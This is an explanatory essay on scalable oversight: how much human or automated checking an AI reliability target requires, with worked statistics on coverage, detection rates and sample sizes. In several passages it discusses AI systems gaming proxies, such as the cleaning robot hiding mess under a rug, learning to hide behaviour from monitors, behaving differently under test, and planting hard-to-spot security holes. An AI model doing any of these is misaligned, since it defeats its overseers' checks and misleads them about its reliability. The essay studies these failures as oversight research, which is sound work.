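# Scalable oversight on a limited budget: how much checking a reliability target requires

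## Oversight as a limited resource

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI research that studies how to judge and train AI systems well when good judgement of their work is scarce, expensive or hard to give. People who train or use these systems can check only a small part of their output, but the output as a whole must reach some level of reliability. Researchers therefore treat checking as a limited resource. The oversight budget is the total human time, money or computation available for checking, and the reliability target is the highest failure rate acceptable for a given use.

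Software teams now run into the limits of that budget. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described a five-month project at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any of its code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague would normally review first). Reading it all once would have meant more than 2,000 lines a day for each engineer. Human capacity to check quality became the bottleneck, so the team handed almost all review to other AI agents. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, fixing a mistake later takes little effort, while waiting for a reviewer holds up a lot of work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible on a team with low output. He gives no defect rate, so the case shows the strain on reviewers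 more clearly than the consequences of reducing human review.

Anthropic reports the same pressure. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its staff merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all the extra code.

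### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable oversight among five research problems and explained it with a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers want something like the satisfaction a user would feel after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals are proxies, which stand in for the longer inspection but track the real goal imperfectly. For example, a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues asked how designers could make better use of a "limited oversight budget", and suggested combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of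 an imperfect proxy.

Amodei and colleagues formalised this idea as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task) but is still evaluated on the reward from all of them. The visible episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may choose which ones to ask about, which they thought was the more interesting case. A crude baseline learns only from the episodes with visible rewards, which is generally very slow. The goal is to use the unlabelled episodes too, so that the agent learns almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes in simple control tasks,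 such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then moving on to Atari games, where the score on the screen serves as the proxy.

Much of the work in this set-up is learning which easy-to-check signals predict the real reward, and when they stop doing so. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection fairly well, and later that looking for dirt does nearly as well with even less effort. Amodei and colleagues also saw a safety benefit: hiding a mess breaks the link between the easy-to-check signal and the real reward, and an agent that learns mostly through that link has a reason to keep it intact. That argument only works if the rare inspections are thorough enough to find hidden messes.

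Developers of language models use a similar idea. They train a reward model on a limited set of human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same question, to predict how people would rate answers that nobody has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself a proxy, and if developers train against it for too long, its scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

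### Too expensive to judge, or impossible to judge

The user in the cleaning example can judge the office well and lacks only the time, so the robot need not be cleverer than the user. Later definitions shifted the focus from the user's limited time to the system's ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Both *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cite the 2016 paper for a question about systems that may be more capable than the evaluator, but this is at most half of what the 2016 paper asked.

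Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that work on scalable oversight should again focus on cost. He thinks these methods are mainly useful for AI systems that take a great many actions, each of which a human could eventually understand, but only through study too expensive to repeat for every action. A good method then gives better judgement for the same money, or the same judgement for less. He offers two reasons for this focus. First, whoever oversees many actions has to set a budget per action, which will be a tiny part of the whole project's cost. Second, he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not far beyond human ability. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape reviewers who could spend the entire project's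 budget on it, but very plausible that it would escape them at the price anyone will really pay. In an example from the discussion under his post, an agent fixes a bug, runs its tests and submits the change, and a reviewer must decide how good the change is and whether it hides a security hole. The reviewer can read the full record of what the agent did, but this takes a long time.

The opposing view is that extra time does not help with some outputs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is research on whether a future AI system will pursue hidden goals. Nobody can safely test that directly, so researchers must infer it from experiments on weaker models, and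 they may be consistently wrong about what those experiments imply. The solutions may also depend on concepts that humans cannot follow. The alignment researcher Jan Leike made a related point about RLHF in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He said that as AI progresses, models can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not increase.

Shlegeris and Bowkis and colleagues disagree about what more spending on a single judgement would achieve. On Shlegeris's account, accuracy keeps rising until the answer is good, but the affordable amount falls far short of that point. On the account of Bowkis and colleagues, accuracy can level off while the answer is still wrong, and further hours only make the reviewers more confident. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried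 light waves. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example does not wholly support their case, since physics did reach the right answer once someone ran the right experiment. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment research cannot count on that kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system already in use.

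For current systems, the evidence favours the view that oversight is limited by the effort checking takes rather than by what experts can understand. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to swamp human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. Even accounts that aim at superhuman systems tend to use examples about effort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's goal of "amplified oversight", which means feedback as good as a human would give who understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. They give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages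 long, which expert lawyers could verify, but very slowly. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can check that flaw quickly.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, or attack each other's answers, in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever side convinces the judge. The judge should then need to settle only the disputed point, but support for this so far comes more from theory than from trials at scale, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

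As Shlegeris grants, if judging one very subtle action would cost more than the whole AI project, it makes no practical difference whether people call the judgement unaffordable or impossible. In less extreme cases, the two readings lead to different research. If cost is the obstacle, researchers should measure how the quality of human checking changes with the resources behind it, for instance when people audit code for deliberately planted weaknesses. They should also ask whether large models learn enough from each judgement that a few expensive ones would beat many cheap ones, and imagine being able to make a handful of the judgements themselves, with effort. If human judgement stops improving before it is good enough, such measurements need an independent source of truth. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, or finished research whose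 results the model has never seen. They also want to know when skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones.

Bowman and colleagues tested both kinds of difficulty in one experiment. Some participants answered specialised exam questions that required knowledge they lacked. Others had five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The second group could have done the task alone with more time.

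### Units, throughput and latency

Five minutes per question is a budget in human time, the plainest unit. Training experiments more often count expert judgements, meaning costly, high-quality evaluations of a single output by a person or by a stronger model standing in for one. That unit suits training because a learning algorithm uses each judgement in the same way regardless of how long it took. It also hides large differences in expert time, since a judgement that takes a few hours in a clean office counts the same as one that takes weeks on a contract. The third unit is computation, which AI checkers use. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) puts the marginal cost of an AI code review near zero, with many reviews running in parallel.

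Cheap computation does not automatically save human time, though. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of review volume. The survey cannot establish causation, since developers with the longest queues may be more likely to use AI reviewers.

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a budget can fall short. One is throughput, the number of judgements of a given quality that the budget buys, and the other is latency, the delay before each judgement arrives. A hundred reviewers who all answer the next morning have high throughput, but they cannot help when an agent needs immediate approval to run a command. Slow answers also hurt training that continues while the system is in use, because the system's behaviour may have changed by the time the judgements arrive.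 Amodei and colleagues had already noticed both problems with asking a human before every risky action, since the agent may act too often or too fast for people to check.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured review load and review time at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the volume of code changes had grown 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues treat this delay as a correlation, because the labelled changes may have been harder in ways they could not measure.

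### Three uses of a check

People check AI outputs for three different purposes, and a budget that is ample for one can be hopeless for another.

The most familiar purpose of checking is to correct individual outputs. A reviewer who sends back a faulty change improves only that change. The benefit therefore depends on coverage, the share of outputs that are checked, and on the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs among those checked that the checker recognises as faulty. Reviewers who read a random half of the outputs and recognise 60 per cent of the faulty ones among them can remove at most 30 per cent of the faults. The rate of faults left after correction is the residual error rate. An organisation can get more from the same hours through escalation, in which a cheap checker looks at every output and passes the doubtful cases to a more expensive one, usually a person.

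A second purpose of checking is to estimate how often the system fails. The number of checks matters far more here than the share of work checked, so a modest random sample can measure the failure rate across a very large volume of work, although it corrects only the sampled items. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether AI developers understand the research their agents produce. If a quarter of all contributions would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent.

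The last purpose is to supply a training signal, such as labels, rewards or written critiques. One judgement may influence everything the system later produces, which makes this the most productive use of scarce expert time. It is also the riskiest, because the system learns the judge's mistakes as well as their standards. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

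One set of checks rarely serves all three purposes well. Reviewers who pick the most suspicious outputs will correct more faults per hour, but the failure rate among those outputs is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Shah and colleagues warn that a system trained on the verdicts of a monitor, a checker that watches for bad behaviour, may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The monitor would then be a poor guide to which outputs need correcting and how many there are.

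## Where reliability targets come from and what they demand

A system's acceptable failure rate depends on how much work it does and how much harm a failure causes. The expected number of failures equals the volume of work times the failure rate. An AI agent that takes a million actions a day and fails once in a million actions will fail about once a day. If its operator can tolerate only one failure a year, the rate must fall to about one in 365 million actions.

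Accuracy figures that sound excellent can fall far short of industrial standards. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) calculated the accuracy an image classifier would need to meet the loosest numerical level in aviation, one failure per thousand hours. At ten images a second, the classifier handles 36,000 images an hour, so it must get about 99.999997 per cent of them right. The loosest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. Lohn counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system, which overstates failures for a car that sees the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames, but correcting for this would not close the gap.

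The same multiplication means that a count of failures is of little use unless someone also records the volume. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed reports from self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of self-driving mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times Waymo's. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI incidents rarely include how much people used the system, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

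### The price of a bad output

To turn harm into a target, suppose that accepting a good output brings a value V, accepting a bad one causes a loss L, and rejecting an output brings nothing. If the probability that the output is good is q, accepting it is worth qV − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only when q is above L/(V + L). Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this threshold to decide whether a library should publish an AI-written document. The threshold is 50 per cent when L equals V and 99 per cent when L is 99 times V. A target of one failure in a million implies that L is about a million times V. V and L must be in the same unit, which is easy to arrange for a duplicate invoice but hard for a leaked medical record.

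The threshold applies to the reviewer's confidence in a document after checking it, and a partial check may change that confidence very little. Bańka and Chudziak consider a case where half of all documents are sound and the other half each contain two false claims. A reviewer checks some claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. If passing a bad document does four times as much harm as passing a good one does good, the threshold is 80 per cent. To reach it, the reviewer must check 5 claims in a document of 10, or 40 in a document of 80. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the reviewer must check 7 and 53. Checking five claims lets through 22 per cent of bad documents with 10 claims but 88 per cent of those with 80, so padding a bad document with true statements makes it more likely to pass. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on sets of claims from two fact-checking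 datasets, with reviewers who never misjudged a claim they checked. Real reviewers make mistakes, so they would need to check more claims.

### Long chains of steps

Many AI agents carry out long tasks in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If each step independently has an error rate of e, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 1,000-step task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, e must be about 1 in 100,000. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be a very good score on most tests of single steps, but at that rate the task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

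A system built by combining many copies of a weaker one may be more capable than any of its parts but much less reliable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2016, in connection with a plan to build more capable systems this way. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example in which ten decisions that each go wrong 1 per cent of the time produce a combined failure rate of 9.6 per cent. Combining ten of those groups in the same way raises the failure rate to 63 per cent. Christiano's remedy, which he called "reliability amplification", is to use several copies to make failures rarer, for example by having them vote.

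Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. This matters less in a chain where every step must succeed, because the chance that at least one step fails can never exceed the sum of the steps' error rates. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step therefore keeps the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, however the errors are related. If the errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs succeed. Dependence is harmful in systems that rely on one copy of a model to catch another's mistakes.

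The chain formula is also too pessimistic when an agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Pan and colleagues list recoverability, meaning whether people or software can detect, stop or reverse a failure, as a separate dimension of reliability. The formula should count only the steps at which a mistake would be final. An agent that edits a draft a thousand times and then sends one email has perhaps only one such step.

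### What checking can remove

Once there is a target, the next step is to work out how much checking it requires. Let p be the raw error rate, the share of outputs that are faulty before anyone checks them. With coverage c and detection rate d, checking removes a share c·d of all faults, so the residual error rate is

p(1 − c·d).

With a raw error rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, reviewing every output leaves 0.1 per cent of outputs faulty, and reviewing half leaves 0.55 per cent. The table gives the residual error rate for other detection rates and shares reviewed, at the same raw error rate.

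| Detection rate | 10% coverage | 50% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.94% | 0.70% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.91% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.505% | 0.01% |

Raising a checker's detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the remaining faults tenfold at full coverage, but makes almost no difference at 10 per cent coverage, because most faults never reach the checker.

Coverage cannot go above 100 per cent, so the lowest residual rate that review can reach is p(1 − d). If p is 1 per cent and d is 90 per cent, a team with a target of 0.2 per cent can reach it by reviewing about 89 per cent of outputs. A team with a target of 0.05 per cent cannot reach it by reviewing more, and money spent on extra reviewers who work to the same standard is wasted. That team needs a better way of checking or a system that makes fewer mistakes. Getting from a raw error rate of 1 per cent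 to one in a million by checking alone would take a checker that catches 99.99 per cent of faults.

If an agent makes one error per thousand steps and must finish a 1,000-step task 99 per cent of the time, a checker that looks at every step has to catch 99 per cent of the errors before they do harm.

A larger budget can still help if it raises the detection rate, for instance by giving reviewers more time per output, though Shlegeris disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how far that works. Until reviewers have covered every output, they can either read more outputs or read each one more carefully. Under the formula, the best length of review is then the one that catches the most faults per hour. If a quick look finds half the faults and a look ten times as long finds 90 per cent, the quick look is better at this stage. But quick looks may catch none of the faults that only show up after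 a full reading, such as a well-hidden security hole.

The formula assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random, repair every fault they recognise and add no new ones. If they choose suspicious outputs, c should be the share of all faults that are in the outputs they review, which can be much higher than the share of outputs reviewed. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and lead them to discard good work.

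Safety engineers already use something close to the detection rate d. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a paper on AI in cars, describes a separate monitor that watches an AI component and puts the vehicle into a safe state when the component fails. Engineers call the monitor's ability to notice failures "diagnostic coverage".

### When the average is good enough

The residual error rate is an average, so it is a sensible target only if no single failure is a disaster. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This holds only if AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources before their developers can correct them.

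Christiano also states the goal formally. Compared with a system that always acts as it should, the total loss should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, T is the number of decisions, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given judgement. With four times as many decisions, the permitted total loss only doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. The permitted loss also grows in proportion to k, which is the latency that Shlegeris worried about.

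The standard proof of such a bound covers only a mathematically simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano expects, on heuristic grounds, that neural networks behave similarly. The argument also assumes an overseer who can score every decision correctly, and providing that overseer is the hard part. A low-stakes system can still do harm. Christiano describes a world in which no single decision can do much damage, but thousands of small changes that people cannot understand make things steadily worse.

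In a high-stakes setting, one failure can be catastrophic and retraining comes too late, so the target has to cover the system's worst behaviour on any input it might meet. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher, describes this division of the alignment problem into scalable oversight and the minimisation of catastrophes, which Ziegler credits to Christiano. Ziegler's own experiment was on the catastrophe side. A classifier screened a language model's outputs, and the system kept drawing new ones until one passed. The filter could be very strict because rejecting an output only meant drawing another. An agent that has to respond to an emergency within seconds doesn't have time to keep drawing new outputs.

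An average can also be misleading when a few failures cause most of the harm. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and say that with AI agents most failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in a thousand cost a dollar each and the other costs a million dollars. The average is about $1,001, almost all of it from one case. A reviewer who examined 100 failures at random would miss that case about nine times out of ten and estimate the average at one dollar.

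### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

The harm a judge's mistakes do in training depends more on whether the system can learn to cause them than on how many there are. Suppose a judge scores outputs 1 for good and 0 for bad, and gets 10 per cent of the scores wrong at random. Good outputs then average 0.9 and bad ones 0.1. The system needs more examples to learn the difference, but training still pushes it towards good outputs.

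Suppose the judge of the cleaning robot from the 2016 paper never looks under the rug. A robot that really cleans succeeds in 80 per cent of rooms and earns 0.8 on average, while one that sweeps the mess under the rug earns 1 every time. Even if only one run in a thousand used the trick at first, training will reinforce it until the robot does little else, and the judge will go from being wrong about one run in a thousand to being wrong about nearly all of them. In the residual error formula, each kind of fault has its own p and d, and Bowkis and colleagues expect p to rise wherever d is lowest.

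The judge can prevent this without catching every hidden mess. If a robot earns nothing when caught, honest cleaning earns more reward as long as the judge looks under the rug in more than a fifth of inspections, chosen at random. Checking at that rate could miss almost four-fifths of the hidden messes, so it would be a poor way to correct individual rooms. The calculation no longer holds if the robot finds a hiding place that the judge never examines. Random mistakes can also cause harm directly. A reviewer who approves an agent's commands one by one and lets through a random tenth of the dangerous ones allows real damage each time, whatever the system learns from it.

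### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and cars have set numerical reliability targets for decades. Many use a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Lohn gives approximate failure rates for the four levels of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Functions that run all the time have an hourly limit, and functions that are rarely needed have a limit per use.

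| Level | Running continuously | Called on rarely |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 failure in 100 million hours | 1 in 10,000 uses |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,000 uses |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 uses |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 uses |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) equates SIL 4 for railways with one failure in 100,000 years, which is the strict end of the band. The loose end, shown in the table, is about one failure in 11,000 years.

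The level depends on the hazard. Carmakers use their own version, with grades from A to D, and rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could control it. Lohn's examples include an accidental airbag deployment, which gets a D, the strictest grade, and the failure of both rear lights, which gets an A. Human oversight lowers the grade, so a frequent, life-threatening hazard gets a D if the driver can hardly control it but only a B if the driver can control it easily. Lohn points out that as cars take over more of the driving, the driver is less able to step in and the grades have to rise. Engineers can also meet a D with two independent components that each meet a B.

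These levels do not carry over easily to AI. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software faults come from the design, so the industry demands more rigorous development methods at higher levels, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains. A software SIL is therefore mostly evidence about how the program was built. Khlaaf argues that this is not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Even for ordinary software, the numbers are only a rough guide. Lohn points to a warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that software errors cannot be given probabilities the way random hardware failures can.

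*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far short of what a SIL requires. The gap is real, but accuracy is the share of inputs a model handles correctly, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them requires the number of decisions per hour and the share of wrong decisions that lead to danger.

That conversion is also much of the difficulty for cars. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and can hand control back to the driver. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds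 a similar gap in earlier research, which proposed a way to set performance targets for models but did not explain how it would work.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that AI developers' own safety tiers, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, could be an analogue of safety integrity levels (SILs), though it acknowledges long-standing reservations about SILs. The resemblance is loose because a developer's tier usually depends on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs, but not how often those safeguards may fail.

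### Targets that regulators and developers have published

European Union rules from 2022 on fully automated vehicles required manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, drawing on accident data and on how competent, careful human drivers perform. A footnote gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This target comes from comparison with existing transport and needs no estimate of V or L. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, could meet it and still cause about one death every 100 days. Showing by test driving alone that a vehicle meets the target would take tens of millions of hours. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

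Numerical targets are rarer for general-purpose AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that the safety practices emerging among developers of the most advanced models often do not match established risk management, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 per cent for how it set its risk tolerance. The developer promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and set no acceptance criteria for the risk that its own model might be misaligned. The assessment's standard was a maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

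xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numbers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The 1-in-20 figure limits what the safeguards miss, so it requires a detection rate of at least 95 per cent. The number of dangerous answers that get out also depends on how many people ask and how often. Someone who tried 20 restricted questions, each with an independent 1-in-20 chance of an answer, would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. The 1-in-2 limit on dishonesty is hard to connect to any acceptable level of harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong,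 called both thresholds near-meaningless. It also pointed out that xAI had played down a coding model's MASK results because of the model's intended use, although the framework made no such exception.

By June 2026, xAI had removed the numbers from its framework. The new version (xAI, 2026) says the company estimates the probability and severity of harm and releases a model only if the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. It does not specify an acceptable probability, so outsiders cannot work out how much testing would show that a model had met the standard.

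## Statistical theory of what a limited number of checks can prove

When a developer publishes a maximum failure rate, anyone can calculate the fewest checks that could show a system meets it. Suppose a checker examines n randomly chosen outputs and finds no faults. If the system's true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The checker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p only if that chance is 5 per cent or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, n must be at least about 3/p, or about 4.61/p for 99 per cent confidence. The exact version of this formula, at 99 per cent confidence, gives the 90 audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for a failure rate of 5 per cent.

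The table prices the bound at five minutes a check and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Target | Clean checks for 95% confidence | Reviewer time | Clean checks for 99% confidence | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 461 | 38 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 4,610 | 384 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.25 person-years | 46,100 | 1.9 person-years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 125 person-years | 4.61 million | 192 person-years |

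A small team can do 250 hours of checking, but hardly anyone will spend 125 person-years on one version of one system. In principle, the checking has to start over whenever the developer retrains the system.

These figures assume that the checker finds no faults. If it finds one, 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.7/p checks in total, and if it finds two, about 6.3/p. A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. With 3/p checks and no faults allowed, a system whose true failure rate is half the target passes only 22 per cent of the time, and one at a tenth of the target passes 74 per cent of the time.

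Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system that misses the target has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers test 100 systems that all fall just short, about five will pass. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the system meets the target.

### Unrepresentative samples and imperfect checkers

The calculation assumes that the sampled outputs are representative of the ones that matter. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Wiesbrock puts the ratio in Germany at about four cats to three dogs, which makes the right figure there 90.7 per cent. Testing more pictures in the same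 proportions would make each tester more confident in the wrong figure. The same problem arises when users make requests that an AI system's testers did not think of, or when the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it. Reviewers sometimes deliberately depart from random sampling to find more faults, and the bound then does not apply without adjustment.

A clean check also shows only that the checker noticed nothing wrong. If the checker detects a fraction d of faults, checks reveal faults at a rate of p·d, so the number of clean checks needed rises to about 3/(p·d). For a target of 1 in 1,000, a checker who detects 60 per cent of faults needs 5,000 clean checks, and one who detects 10 per cent needs 30,000. The tester also has to know d. A tester who believes d is 90 per cent will stop after 3,333 clean checks, but if d is really 30 per cent, those checks support a claim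 of only about 1 in 333. Testers can measure d by planting faults and counting how many the checker finds, but planted faults may be easier to spot than those the system produces itself.

An average detection rate can be misleading too. Suppose a reviewer catches nearly every ordinary bug but never recognises one kind of security hole. For that kind, d is zero, so no number of checks is enough. Three million clean reviews would be just as likely from a system that leaves such a hole in every output as from one that never does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this situation.

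At strict targets, false alarms also create a lot of work. A checker who wrongly flags 1 good output in 1,000 will raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million checks. Someone has to investigate each flag, because a single real fault would end the fault-free run.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced these numbers long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cited the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They did not think it excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

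The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing such a rate would require. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single unit would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 units running side by side, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

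Fixing faults as testing finds them does not help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and that waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Those left rarely cause failures, so removing each one does little good. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

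Besides test results, engineers know how a system was built and how similar systems have behaved. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting from a prior belief and updating it on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first showed that the Bayesian approach changes little for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing. In their model, after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system must therefore have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion. The model also gives 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below p after 3/p failure-free hours, as the simple bound does.

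Strong prior evidence can shorten a test a great deal, provided it rules out failure rates that are above the target but too low for the test to detect. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system fails once in a million outputs and a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 1,000. The worse system would pass 3,000 checks without a failure only 5 per cent of the time, so after such a run the assessor can be over 99 per cent sure of the one-in-a-million rate. But if the worse possibility is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that system would pass 97 per cent of the time, and the assessor's confidence stays close to 90 per cent, nearly all of it from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for longer tests: an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to hold that belief from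 the start.

It is hard to find evidence that justifies such a belief. One possible source is the development method's record. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, an assessor with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 per cent, far below the certainty needed for a billion-hour claim. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

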